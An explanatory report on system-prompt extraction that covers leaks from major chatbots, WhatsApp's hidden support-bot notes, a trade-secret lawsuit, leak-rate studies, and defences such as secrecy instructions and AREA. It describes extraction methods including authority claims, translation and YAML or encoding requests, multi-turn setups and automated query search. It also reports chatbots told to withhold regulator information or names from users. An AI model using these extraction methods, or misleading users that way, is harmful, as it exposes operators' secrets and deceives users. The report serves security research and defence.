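People who extract a chatbot's hidden instructions usually post them online, whereas researchers have to search for backdoors. Since 2023, users have obtained the instructions of most of the leading chatbots by tricking the model or just asking for them. In October 2026, WhatsApp exposed part of its support chatbot's instructions through a mistake in its web pages, without anyone attacking the model.

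### Bing Chat and ChatGPT

Microsoft opened a preview of its search chatbot, Bing Chat, on 7 February 2023. A day later Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, used prompt injection to make it print the text at the start of its context. The text contained the chatbot's internal name, Sydney, an instruction not to disclose that name, and rules on style, copyright and harmful requests.

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained the same list by a different method, posing as a developer at OpenAI, which supplied the model. The chatbot was unlikely to have invented the same text for both of them, and Microsoft then confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine. It described them as controls that it was still adjusting, and said it was phasing out the name. Liu's original request stopped working within days, but he soon got the text again with a different one.

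In mid-2024 a Reddit user typed a short greeting into ChatGPT and received its instructions in reply, without trying to extract them. The instructions called for brief answers in the phone app, limited the image generator to one picture per request and explained when to search the web. Perhaps the greeting gave the model so little to answer that it repeated the text just before it, much as Microsoft's scanner gets a model to reproduce training data by giving it no message at all. OpenAI stopped the greeting from having this effect but does not appear to have confirmed the text. The best evidence that it was real is that other users had been extracting similar rules about images for months.

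### The goblin rule and Johnson's collection

One of the most widely quoted chatbot rules of 2026 forbids OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. OpenAI posted the instructions itself with Codex's open-source code, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, though people often discuss the rule as a leak. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) found the ban twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions for the GPT-5.5 model, alongside rules against emojis and destructive commands.

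OpenAI then traced the habit to training meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive*. The training had accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures, and these spread to the model's other answers. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. The rule in the prompt was a quicker repair because it needed no retraining. It is less clear how well the repairs worked. According to the Greek news site in.gr, the rule had solved the problem, but TidBITS reported in May that ChatGPT was still bringing up goblins. The rule was written for Codex, however, so its effect in Codex may have been different.

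In the same month, The Washington Post reported on a much larger set of prompts, which Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist from Iceland, had persuaded popular chatbots to reveal. The Post interviewed Anna Neumann, a researcher at the German research centre RC Trust, which describes the article in *Understanding the Secret Commands Behind AI*. The prompts ran from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot, according to in.gr's *Τι κρύβεται στους αόρατους κανόνες που υπακούν τα chatbot* ("What lies in the invisible rules that chatbots obey"). Most of the rules concerned personality or company policy. For example, Claude was never to reproduce song lyrics, and ChatGPT was to avoid certain stock phrases.

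Johnson's public archive is larger than the set in the Post's article. Billions Network's *The instructions behind the machine* counted about 250 files from twelve AI developers, dating from 2024 to 2026, and found that the longest instructions were about 200 times as long as the shortest. In the Post's set, the longest were about twelve times as long as the shortest. The archive's range is probably wider because it also includes older and more specialised prompts.

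### How to check an extracted prompt

A model asked for its system prompt can invent one. Its training data contains many prompts, so the invented text may have plausible headings and rules. Orange's *Understanding What Shapes an AI Model’s Responses*, which analyses prompts posted on GitHub, cautions that how they were extracted is not clearly documented. Readers of such a collection can't tell whether the compiler checked each prompt or copied a single answer from the model.

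The simplest check is to extract the text again in new conversations. Invented details tend to change from one attempt to the next, while a real prompt stays the same. Repetition also corrects copying errors. Suppose a model copies each word of a 3,500-word prompt correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. The chance of a perfect copy is

0.999^3,500 ≈ 3%

so nearly every copy contains a mistake, and the average is 3.5 mistakes. If a tester makes three copies and keeps the wording on which at least two agree, the expected number of wrong words falls to about

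3,500 × 3 × 0.001² ≈ 0.01

Errors in repeated extractions aren't fully independent, because the same model may tidy up the same awkward phrase every time. A tester who uses different extraction methods, as Liu and von Hagen did, is less likely to repeat the same mistake.

A model can give consistent text that isn't in its system prompt. In late 2025 Richard Weiss was extracting the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 when the model produced a long section about Claude's character. He generated the answer ten more times and got almost identical wording. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, records that Anthropic staff confirmed the document and that the company later published an official version. The model had memorised the document because Anthropic used it in training, and it wasn't part of the system prompt. Weiss's repetitions showed that the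 text was real, but not where it was stored.

Agreement between users who extracted the same prompt is stronger evidence if they worked separately. If one user has already posted the text, another may copy the wording, or the model may find it through a web search. Small differences between versions don't prove that a prompt is false, because companies change their prompts and test several versions at once. Prompts can also vary by platform. The 2024 ChatGPT instructions included a rule for the phone app that a user on the website might not receive.

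A tester can also look for behaviour that only hidden text would explain. In August 2025, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's programming interface, with no system prompt of his own, and got the correct answer. A model's training ends before its release, so its weights can't contain the current date. When he added an instruction to speak French, the model gave the same date in French. OpenAI was evidently supplying hidden text that included the date and that his instruction did not replace. The test does not reveal what else that text contained.

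A company's confirmation is the best evidence that a leaked prompt is genuine, although a general confirmation doesn't establish that every line is accurate. When a company publishes its prompt, testers can check how accurately an extraction method recovers it. If a method accurately recovers Claude's published instructions, testers have more reason to trust it on a chatbot whose instructions are secret, though it may produce different errors on another company's model.

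### WhatsApp's help pages

None of these checks was necessary for the WhatsApp leak, because the instructions came from the source code of WhatsApp's help pages, not from a model. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes how Saltman's company, Redact, found them on 8 October. A browser receives this code and displays only part of it, but anyone can read the rest with a standard browser function.

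Redact went on to read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them (about 15%). The blocks were labelled "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude", which suggests that WhatsApp's software was meant to add them to the chatbot's context with the relevant help article. They are therefore better described as hidden context, in OWASP's sense, than as one system prompt. The chatbot probably had other instructions that the pages did not expose.

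The most controversial note was on the page about deleting an account. WhatsApp lets users delete an account only from inside the app, on their main phone and with a working number. For users who had lost either, the chatbot was instructed to explain that WhatsApp deletes deactivated accounts after 30 days and inactive ones after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. It was not to recommend contacting "any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority", or to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually or that the user could try another phone. Saltman describes the result as a wait of up to a year, but that applies to American users. European users, who are covered by the EU's data protection law (GDPR), would generally wait 120 days.

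Another note, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied when a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court. The chatbot was not to cite WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, or mention privacy laws even if the user brought them up. Instead, it was to send the user to a qualified legal professional.

Most of the other blocks were routine. The table gives examples, including some that protect users, from Infobae and TecnoAndroid's *WhatsApp, il chatbot di supporto aveva 102 istruzioni nascoste*.

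| Situation | What the chatbot was to do |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp has banned an account and the app offers no review button | Present the decision as final and discourage the user from asking ordinary support to lift the ban |
| The user has reported someone | Not explain how WhatsApp reviews the report or how long it takes |
| The user wants a refund for WhatsApp Plus, a paid subscription | Refer the user to the app store |
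| The user is under age | Not suggest giving a false age |
| The user is the victim of a scam | Not advise deleting messages that could serve as evidence |
| The user is deaf or hard of hearing | Treat this as background information, not as the support request |

WIRED reported the findings on 19 October. Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026), which summarises that report, says Meta, WhatsApp's owner, removed the text after WIRED asked about it. According to Saltman's checks, the text was removed between 21:40 UTC on 15 October and 02:08 UTC on 18 October. The notes appear in the Internet Archive's 9 October copy of the deletion page but not in its 18 October copy. RBC-Ukraine's *Скандальный слив кода* ("Scandalous code leak") reports that journalists checked the archived code and confirmed the text.

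WhatsApp's spokesman, Joshua Breckman, acknowledged that the notes were instructions for the support chatbot and blamed a bug, since fixed, for exposing them. He said the company wanted its chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". TecnoAndroid points out that the mistake he admitted was exposing the rules. The reported statements do not mention withdrawing them, so the chatbot may still follow them even though they no longer appear on the pages.

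WhatsApp can reasonably stop its support chatbot from judging lawsuits, and it may have good security reasons to refuse manual deletion when it can't verify who is asking. But *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (Cornelißen, 2026) argues that telling users a regulator exists is not legal advice. WhatsApp's European privacy policy names the Irish Data Protection Commission and the right to complain to other authorities. The chatbot could have pointed to that policy without interpreting any law, so the note on deletion went further than Breckman's explanation requires.

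Redact did not test the chatbot, so nobody has shown that a user received an incomplete answer because of these rules. European users keep their right to complain whatever a chatbot tells them. Redact sells software for deleting social media posts in bulk, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check its quotations against the archived pages.

The exposure could also have affected other companies' AI systems. Cornelißen reports that WhatsApp's server sent the hidden blocks to Google's and Bing's crawlers too. If another company's assistant read a page's full code, it might have followed the notes as commands and withheld the same information from its own users, which would be an accidental prompt injection. An assistant that read only the visible text would have missed the notes. Breckman did not say whether other chatbots had read the notes or how long the notes had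 been exposed. Redact checked 300 Facebook and Instagram help pages and found no similar blocks.

Nobody asked the chatbot for its instructions, so training it to refuse such requests would not have prevented this leak. WhatsApp could have found the error by searching the code of its own help pages, as Redact did. Google's Merchant Center prompt also leaked through an ordinary software error, but it appeared on the screen, where any seller could notice it.

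### Prompts as trade secrets

At least one company has gone to court to protect its prompt. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot, sued a rival, Pathway Medical, and its co-founder Louis Mullie in a federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence (2025) alleged that they had used dozens of prompt injection attacks to steal trade secrets and build a "copycat" product. OpenEvidence allows only medical professionals to use its chatbot, and it accused Pathway of using a practitioner's credentials to get in.

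The complaint also alleged computer fraud, copyright violations, breach of contract and unfair competition. It called the system prompt the "constitutional framework of any LLM", as quoted in JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*. This exaggerates the prompt's role, since a model's abilities come mainly from its weights.

In June 2025, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that OpenEvidence had not shown that Pathway obtained anything secret, and that questioning a chatbot through its public interface was lawful reverse engineering. According to Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law*, Pathway also said the prompt was still confidential and called its own conduct normal testing of a competitor's product. If the attempts to extract the prompt did fail, the case could not have settled whether a prompt remains a trade secret after it leaks.

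OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint in August, the same month that the medical technology company Doximity announced it was buying Pathway. In October OpenEvidence voluntarily dropped the case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that the dismissal was without prejudice, so OpenEvidence could bring the claims again, and that it planned to pursue them in its existing lawsuit against Doximity. The Pathway case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the prompt was a trade secret. OpenEvidence settled a similar lawsuit against Vera Health on undisclosed terms, according to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs Vera Health*, so that case didn't produce a ruling on the question either.

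US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and its secrecy has economic value. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, asks whether a prompt can still qualify if the model discloses it freely. OpenEvidence could point to its restrictions on who may use the service, and security measures don't have to be perfect to be reasonable. A defendant could reply that the risk of extraction is well known and that OWASP tells developers not to treat prompts as secrets. Stronger evidence that any user can extract a prompt with a simple request makes it harder to argue that the owner protected it.

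### Publishing the rules

Other companies publish at least part of their prompts. Anthropic has an archive of Claude's chat prompts going back to July 2024, and Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI developer to publish such prompts. He did not count Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which began posting its Grok chatbot's prompts on GitHub in May 2025, just after an unauthorised change to the prompt led Grok to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

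OpenEvidence's prompt may be valuable to a competitor even though Anthropic publishes its own prompts. Anthropic's main product is its model, which nobody can copy from a prompt. A company that adapts an existing model to medicine may have much more to lose. Published prompts can also be incomplete. When Anthropic published its Claude 4 prompts in 2025, it omitted the descriptions of the chatbot's tools, which users then extracted.

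Leaks are easiest to defend as a public service when they reveal a rule that affects what users learn about the company or its owner. Katz's *The Hidden Impact of System Prompts in AI Interactions* discusses reports that Grok 3 was instructed not to name Musk or Donald Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation. xAI said in February 2025 that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. Users who saw only Grok's answers could not have known why those names were missing. Johnson similarly told the Post that a prompt sometimes reveals that a model isn't being honest with the user because its instructions tell it not to be.

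Users who know a rule still don't know how much it changes the answers, as Orange points out, and the goblin rule shows that an instruction may have only limited success. The text is still evidence of what the company wanted, and researchers can use it to decide which behaviour to test. Extraction is useful even when a company publishes its prompts, because outsiders can compare the published version with what the chatbot receives.

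The rules that users have most reason to know are often of little use to competitors. OpenEvidence claims its instructions have commercial value because they make its product work better, but a rival would gain nothing from learning that WhatsApp's chatbot is not allowed to recommend a regulator. WhatsApp could have published that rule without revealing any technical work, and users would then have known to look up the regulator themselves.

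## How often commercial applications give up their system prompts

People mostly extract the prompts of famous chatbots, so public collections of leaked prompts are a poor guide to how often ordinary applications leak theirs. Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms and found that 89% leaked (*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, 2026). Two other large studies found similar rates, one for OpenAI's custom GPTs and one for the models on which such applications run. The three studies counted different things, so their rates are not directly comparable.

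### 1,200 applications on six platforms

The platforms were OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent builders of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The researchers, mostly from Zhejiang University in China, picked 200 applications from each platform that varied in category, function and popularity. Like any user, they could only send messages through the public interface. They gathered attack queries from public security communities and had a program submit each query ten times to every application, because a model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time.

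The researchers didn't have the original prompts to compare with the answers. When they could reach an application's developer, they asked whether the text was genuine. Otherwise, they considered an answer a possible leak only if the same query produced text with the same meaning in at least seven of ten attempts. Two researchers then read the logs separately, and both had to agree that the answer was a leak.

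The seven-in-ten rule excludes most invented prompts, but perhaps not all. An application's name often reveals its purpose, so a model might invent much the same plausible instructions for a "travel planner" in every conversation. Yang and colleagues wrote to 368 developers about the leaks but don't report how many confirmed the leaked text.

| Platform | A | B | C | D | E | F | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
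| Applications that leaked | 178 | 181 | 186 | 162 | 170 | 187 | 1,064 |
| Leak rate | 89.0% | 90.5% | 93.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% | 93.5% | 88.7% |

The gap between platforms D and F is about 3.8 times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance in which applications were chosen. But the paper anonymizes the platforms, so readers can't link the gap to a particular model or filter.

The paper also gives no rates by type of application, but the platforms differ in the types they host. The GPT Store and Poe mainly host applications that consist of little more than a system prompt, while the other four let developers add tools and workflows. Whichever letters the paper assigns to those four, between 691 and 732 of their 800 applications (86% to 92%) must have leaked their system prompts. The platforms designed for more complex agents are therefore not much safer, if at all.

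About 52% of the leaking applications, or roughly 553, had an instruction in the prompt not to reveal it. Nobody could read the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak. But even if all 136 had such an instruction, the leak rate among applications with one would still be

553 / (553 + 136) ≈ 80%

Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, in enough detail to help someone copy it. Few contained anything more sensitive. About 5% described internal workflows, another 5% included content from the application's private documents, and 2.9% gave personal details of the developer, such as a home address. Only 1.6%, or about 17 applications, exposed access keys or similar secrets. A popular travel planner's prompt contained a key for the mapping service Amap. The developer cancelled the key after the researchers' warning.

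By OWASP's reasoning, those 17 cases are the serious ones, since most of the others exposed only the developer's instructions. Alibaba and Baidu were stricter and classified the reported leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. The other four companies acknowledged the reports without rating them.

### One request to thousands of custom GPTs

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT to which someone has added instructions, and sometimes files or tools. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) used a random 5% sample from a list of 349,000 custom GPTs. In that sample, 14,904 were still available, and 92.20% of these were vulnerable to prompt leakage according to the abstract, or 92.90% according to the main text.

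Both figures come from tests of only part of the 14,904 GPTs. The researchers tested seven categories in full, but only 200 GPTs each from the "Other" category and the uncategorised group, which together contain more than 10,000. The category counts add up to about 4,318 leaks among 4,648 GPTs, which gives the 92.9% in the main text. Leak rates ranged only from 88.5% for image generators to 95.3% for programming assistants, and popular GPTs were not reliably safer than obscure ones.

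The test was much simpler than the one by Yang's team. A program sent every GPT the same request, and the researchers recorded whether it disclosed its instructions. The paper describes no repeated attempts and no comparison with the creators' original text, so the researchers may have counted some invented prompts as leaks. They may also have missed GPTs that would have disclosed their instructions in response to a different request.

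The same request failed on all eight of OpenAI's standard models. But the researchers had worded it for custom GPTs, so this is weak evidence that ChatGPT's own instructions were better protected. The list of GPTs also dates from March 2024, so it leaves out any built since.

### A secret code in 363 models

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tested models instead of applications. In a project called Nevan, the researchers gave every model the same short system prompt, with a random 16-character code and an order to protect it. They took the models from OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies through one interface. After removing duplicates, they had 363 models, and they fixed the list on 6 October 2026.

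The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash under a researcher's direction. A separate program checked every response for the code and reported to the agent whether the attempt had worked. The program replaced the code with a placeholder so that the agent couldn't carry it into its next conversation.

The agent obtained the code from 296 models, or 81.5%. The rate is 85.5% without the 17 models that the researchers discarded because they couldn't test them, such as those that produce only audio.

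The other 50 models never produced the code, including some of the strongest on the list, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Ten of the 15 Claude models leaked it, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Newer models were not always safer. GPT-5 did not leak the code, but its successors GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did, as did the recent open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

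The resistant models faced a fairly persistent attack. Once the easier models had leaked, about 2,700 further conversations produced only one more code. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues still caution that a failed attack shows only that the techniques they tried didn't work. They also didn't repeat each technique a set number of times on each model, so some differences between similar models may be due to chance.

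### What counts as a leak

Researchers who know the original prompt can score an answer in several ways. Suppose a garden shop's chatbot has this 20-word system prompt: "You are Pip, a garden shop's assistant. Recommend only plants we sell. Never discuss refunds. The staff code is FERN4821." A customer asks what the chatbot does, and it answers, "I'm Pip, a garden shop's assistant. I suggest only plants we sell and can't talk about refunds."

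- Exact match requires the whole prompt to appear word for word. This answer fails.
- The share of text recovered is the number of the prompt's words that reappear in the same order, divided by the length of the prompt. Here, it is 10/20, or 50%.
- Recovery of a planted secret requires the code to appear exactly. This answer fails.
- For judgement by another model, a language model compares the answer with the original. In their laboratory tests, Yang's team had GPT-4.1 rate the similarity from 1 to 10. This answer might get a 7, since it conveys everything except the code.

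An answer that contained only the code would score very differently.

| Measure | Answer that describes the rules | Answer that gives only the code |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | No | No |
| Share of text recovered | 50% | 5% |
| Planted secret recovered | No | Yes |
| Rating by another model (illustrative) | 7 out of 10 | 2 out of 10 |

No single score measures both kinds of damage, because a competitor who wants to copy the chatbot would prefer the first answer and a thief would prefer the second.

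Each measure also has its own errors. Exact match is too strict for long prompts, because one wrong word in thousands counts as a failure. A model used as a judge can recognise a paraphrase, but the rating depends on which model is used. Yang's team also compared the embeddings of the system prompt and the model's response, but this similarity score rose when a model explained its refusal at length, even if it revealed none of the prompt.

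Checking for Nevan's exact code gives an unambiguous result, but it misses secrets that leak in pieces. The researchers noticed behaviour in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro that might let an attacker confirm guesses about the code without ever seeing it in full. Each of the code's 16 characters can be any of 62 letters and digits, so there are 62¹⁶, or about 5 × 10²⁸, possible codes. If a chatbot's replies revealed whether each character was right, an attacker would need at most 16 × 62 = 992 guesses.

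### Why the three rates aren't comparable

The number of attempts can matter as much as the measure. Suppose a chatbot reveals its prompt in half of all independent attempts. A tester who asks once, as in the custom GPT study, has a 50% chance of finding the leak. A tester who asks ten times and requires seven leaks, as Yang's team did when it lacked a developer's confirmation, has a 17% chance. If one leak in ten attempts is enough, the chance is 99.9%. Nevan's agent needed only one success, and Yang's team improved its odds by trying many different queries.

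Even so, Nevan has the lowest rate of the three. It included the newest models, and all of its prompts told the model to protect the code, whereas nearly half of the leaking applications in Yang's study had no such instruction. The code was also harder to reveal by accident than a system prompt, since a model that describes its rules in its own words has leaked its prompt but not necessarily the code.

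The studies also count different things. In Nevan, a little-used role-playing model counts as much as GPT-6 Astra, so 81.5% is a share of the models OpenRouter lists, not an estimate of how many applications leak. Yang's study comes closest to measuring the risk for applications people use, but it gives equal weight to six platforms of different sizes and doesn't report how many users each application has.

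### Ways to extract a prompt

The simplest attack is to ask directly for the hidden text, sometimes while claiming authority, such as for an audit. The attacker needs only access to the chat. This worked well on older applications, as the results for custom GPTs show. In Nevan, two techniques that asked for the instructions in the name of an audit obtained only four codes, but the agent tried these techniques after others had succeeded on most of the models.

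An attacker can also ask for the text in another format or language. A request to translate, simplify or reformat looks like ordinary editing, and the result contains the same information. Nevan's first technique was to ask for a French translation, which obtained the code from 116 models even though the system prompt forbade revealing it through translation. Of the agent's 300 successes, 170 involved a language other than English, counting four models that it tested after the list was fixed. French accounts for 119 of the 170, but the agent tried French first, so this doesn't show that French works best.

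Other attacks take several turns. The attacker gets the model to agree to small, harmless steps before asking for the secret. Each message may look innocent by itself. These attacks require a chat that keeps its history, because the model's earlier answers become part of the context for the next one. One model in Nevan gave up its code in a conversation with five user messages. Another 21 models did so after two messages that presented the chat as a document to label. Most of the agent's attempts used a single message, so Nevan provides little evidence of how well current models withstand long conversations.

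Software can also search for an effective query. Hui and colleagues' PLeak (2024) does this using gradients, which indicate how changing the query would change the model's output. Calculating gradients requires the model's weights. An attacker who can't get a commercial model's weights can instead develop the query on an open-weight model with known system prompts, then send it to the commercial application. The query may not work there, and the attacker has no copy of the real system prompt to check the result against.

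Yang's team tried a similar approach, but had a language model rewrite the queries instead of using gradients. Queries developed on known prompts also extracted prompts the attacker had not seen, as long as the target had no added defence. The team also tested PLeak's published queries on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but combined the results with those of handwritten attacks. It is therefore unclear how well PLeak works on the strongest current models.

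Finally, an attacker can reconstruct a prompt from an application's ordinary answers. In output2prompt, which Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov published in 2024, the attacker gives a set of these answers to a second model trained to infer prompts from their outputs. Yang and colleagues call this "prompt stealing" and treat it separately from leaking, because the application never discloses its prompt.

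To reconstruct a prompt, an attacker only has to use the application normally and train or obtain the second model. Instructing the application to refuse suspicious requests doesn't help, because the attacker makes no suspicious requests. But the method can recover only what influences the answers. It might reveal the garden chatbot's rule about refunds, but not a staff code that never affects what the chatbot says to customers. None of the three studies measured how well reconstruction works on current commercial applications.

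### Why models leak

The system prompt and the user's message reach a language model as one sequence, so the model can copy any part of the system prompt into its reply. A computer can check a user's permissions before it opens a file, but a language model has no such check before it repeats its system prompt.

The only protection inside the model is its learned tendency to rank the system prompt above the user's messages, and those above documents and tool outputs. Wallace and colleagues (2024), cited by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, found that models often give the system prompt and untrusted text the same priority. Training on examples of conflicting instructions made models more robust. But a model that learns to refuse direct requests for its prompt may still treat a request to translate it as a normal task. Another explanation, which the Nevan paper takes from Ye and colleagues (2026),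 is that a model may judge who wrote a passage partly by its style instead of its label. If so, a model could give too much authority to a user's message that sounds like a developer's instruction.

Yang and colleagues looked for the failure inside three open models. They combined 10 system prompts, 200 attack queries and 100 instructions against leaking, which gave 200,000 cases per model. For each case, they measured how much attention the model's answer paid to the protective instruction (A_def) and to the attack query (A_adv):

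defence share = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

The share tended to be lower when the attack succeeded, even for the first token of the answer. The researchers call this "attention drift". A model assigns each earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares of attention with an exponential function, so a small lead in score becomes a larger lead in attention. For a query and an instruction of equal length, the paper's approximation becomes

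attention to query / attention to instruction ≈ (ρ_A / ρ_D) × e^(μ_A − μ_D)

Here, ρ is the fraction of tokens with a score of zero or more, and μ is the average score of those tokens. A stands for the attack query and D for the protective instruction. In successful attacks on Mistral-7B, the query had a ρ of 8.7% and a μ of 0.616, and the instruction had a ρ of 5.8% and a μ of 0.523. The formula gives a ratio of about 1.6 for Mistral-7B and about 1.2 for the two Llama models.

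These advantages are modest, so the averages don't explain why a model would ignore the instruction altogether. A few tokens with unusually high scores may matter more. Low attention to the instruction could also be an effect of the model starting to comply with the attacker, rather than the cause. The team's defence increases attention to the instruction and reduces leaks, which supports a causal role, but it also directly trains the model to refuse.

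## Detecting and blocking prompt extraction

Most operators who protect their system prompt do so by adding a sentence to it that tells the model to keep its instructions secret. This takes almost no effort to add and requires no other changes to the application. It is not enough by itself, since about 52% of the leaking applications that Yang and colleagues found already had such a sentence.

### What a secrecy instruction achieves

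Yang and colleagues also tested secrecy instructions in the laboratory, on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 50 realistic system prompts and 200 attack queries per model, and a language model rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how much of the prompt it revealed. With an instruction written by GPT-4.1, the average rating was between 4.7 and 6.1. Four older defences that also add text to the prompt did no better overall, with average ratings of 5.3 to 7.1. The main results include no undefended models, so they don't show how much the instruction helped.

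*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares models with and without a "sandwich" defense, which puts protective instructions before and after the user's message. Against the automated attack PLeak, the defense cut the share of prompts recovered word for word from 73% to 28% on GPT-2, but only from 95% to 90% on Qwen 2.5.

Whether a secret leaks depends at least as much on the model as on the instruction to protect it. In the Nevan project, all the models had the same instruction to protect a code. Most revealed it, but several of the strongest never did.

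### Requests for encoded output

In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (April 2026), Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi measured how often models that refuse a direct request for their instructions disclose them in another format. They wrote 80 system prompts containing confidential details, such as access keys, and kept the 46 that none of seven models disclosed when asked directly. They then sent a one-sentence request for the instructions, changing only the requested format, with options including YAML and TOML (used for configuration files), Base64 (which turns data into letters and digits) and Morse code. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the answer disclosed anything, counting fragments and paraphrases as leaks.

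The researchers also had GPT-OSS-120B rewrite the prompts. It replaced loose requests for secrecy with explicit rules against revealing any part of the secret or anything that would help reconstruct it. The rules also required the model to refuse requests that would expose the secret, and they took priority over the user's instructions.

| Model | Leaks through Base64, original prompt | Leaks through YAML, original prompt | Leaks through YAML, rewritten prompt |
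|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 9% | 96% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4% | 85% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 4% | 61% | 4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 9% | 89% | 54% |
| Mistral-Small-4 | 21% | 66% | 24% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 17% | 77% | 50% |
| Granite 4.0 | 26% | 50% | 29% |

Sahu and colleagues suggest that models treat a request for YAML as a harmless formatting job. YAML is also easy to produce because only the layout changes, whereas Base64 requires the model to convert every character.

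Rewriting the system prompt reduced leaks through YAML on every model tested and requires no access to the weights. But it made LLaMA-3-8B slightly more likely to leak its prompt through Pig Latin and two other simple letter codes. The paper doesn't report whether the rewritten prompts made the assistants less useful.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. The paper lists 46 prompts for every model, but the rates for Mistral, Phi and Granite are consistent with sets of 29, 30 and 34. The model that rewrote the prompts also judged the results. People checked a sample of its judgements, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with it. Every request used the same template, so the attacker couldn't adapt. The researchers noticed that adding a single word could raise the success rate considerably, so an attacker who tried several wordings would probably succeed more often than the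 table suggests.

### Attention Re-Anchoring

In June 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a way to increase the model's attention to its secrecy instruction. The method is meant to counter the "attention drift" they had observed in successful attacks, in which attention shifts from the instruction to the attack query. The drift begins when the model compares its upcoming output with each earlier token, because the query matches that output more closely than the instruction does.

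The Attention Re-Anchoring (AREA) defence adds a soft prompt directly after the secrecy instruction. A model normally turns each token into a vector from a fixed set. A soft prompt is a short series of extra vectors that need not correspond to any token, so training can adjust them freely while the model's weights stay the same. The model reads the system prompt, the secrecy instruction, the soft prompt and the user's message, in that order.

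Training adjusts the soft prompt to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

total loss = λ_t L_t + λ_b L_b + λ_u L_u

The first loss concerns attention. Let A_def be the average attention that the first output token pays to each token of the secrecy instruction, and A_user the same for the user's message. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

L_t = mean of −log(A_def / A_user)

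The loss is −0.69 if the instruction gets twice as much attention as the message, and +0.69 if it gets half as much. The researchers calculate this loss only on ordinary questions, so that the model learns to attend to the instruction whatever the user asks, rather than to recognise particular attacks.

The second loss, L_b, falls as the model becomes more likely to answer an attack with the refusal sentence from the secrecy instruction. The third, L_u, protects normal behaviour by penalising changes in the model's token probabilities on ordinary questions, measured by KL divergence. Training needs 200 ordinary questions and 20 attack queries, and takes about nine minutes per system prompt on one Nvidia H200 processor.

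The table compares AREA with the secrecy instruction alone and three other defences. PromptKeeper checks the model's answers, while PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the text of the system prompt with learned vectors. Each cell gives leakage (lower is better), then the quality of answers to ordinary questions (higher is better). Language models rated both from 1 to 10.

| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
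|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy instruction only | 4.73 / 7.29 | 6.14 / 7.64 | 5.76 / 6.64 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.58 / 3.99 | 5.85 / 5.57 | 2.53 / 4.45 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.14 / 4.34 | 1.12 / 5.34 | Not applicable |
| SysVec | 1.08 / 3.98 | 1.11 / 4.36 | 1.95 / 4.13 |
| AREA | 1.57 / 6.53 | 1.40 / 7.13 | 2.06 / 6.27 |

AREA brought leakage close to the minimum of 1 and lowered answer quality by 0.4 to 0.8 points. PromptObfuscation and SysVec usually leaked slightly less but made the answers much worse.

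The team also tested attackers who knew how AREA works. Queries designed to defeat it, for example with a long harmless opening to distract the model, got leakage ratings of only 1.0 to 1.3. An automated attacker that kept rewriting its queries had more success when the researchers selected its best attempts by comparing the answers with the real system prompt. After 90 rounds, the answers' similarity in meaning to the prompt reached about 0.67, roughly the same as for models with only a secrecy instruction in the main test. This is an upper bound, because a real attacker doesn't have the prompt. Giving less weight to normal behaviour in training restored some of the protection.

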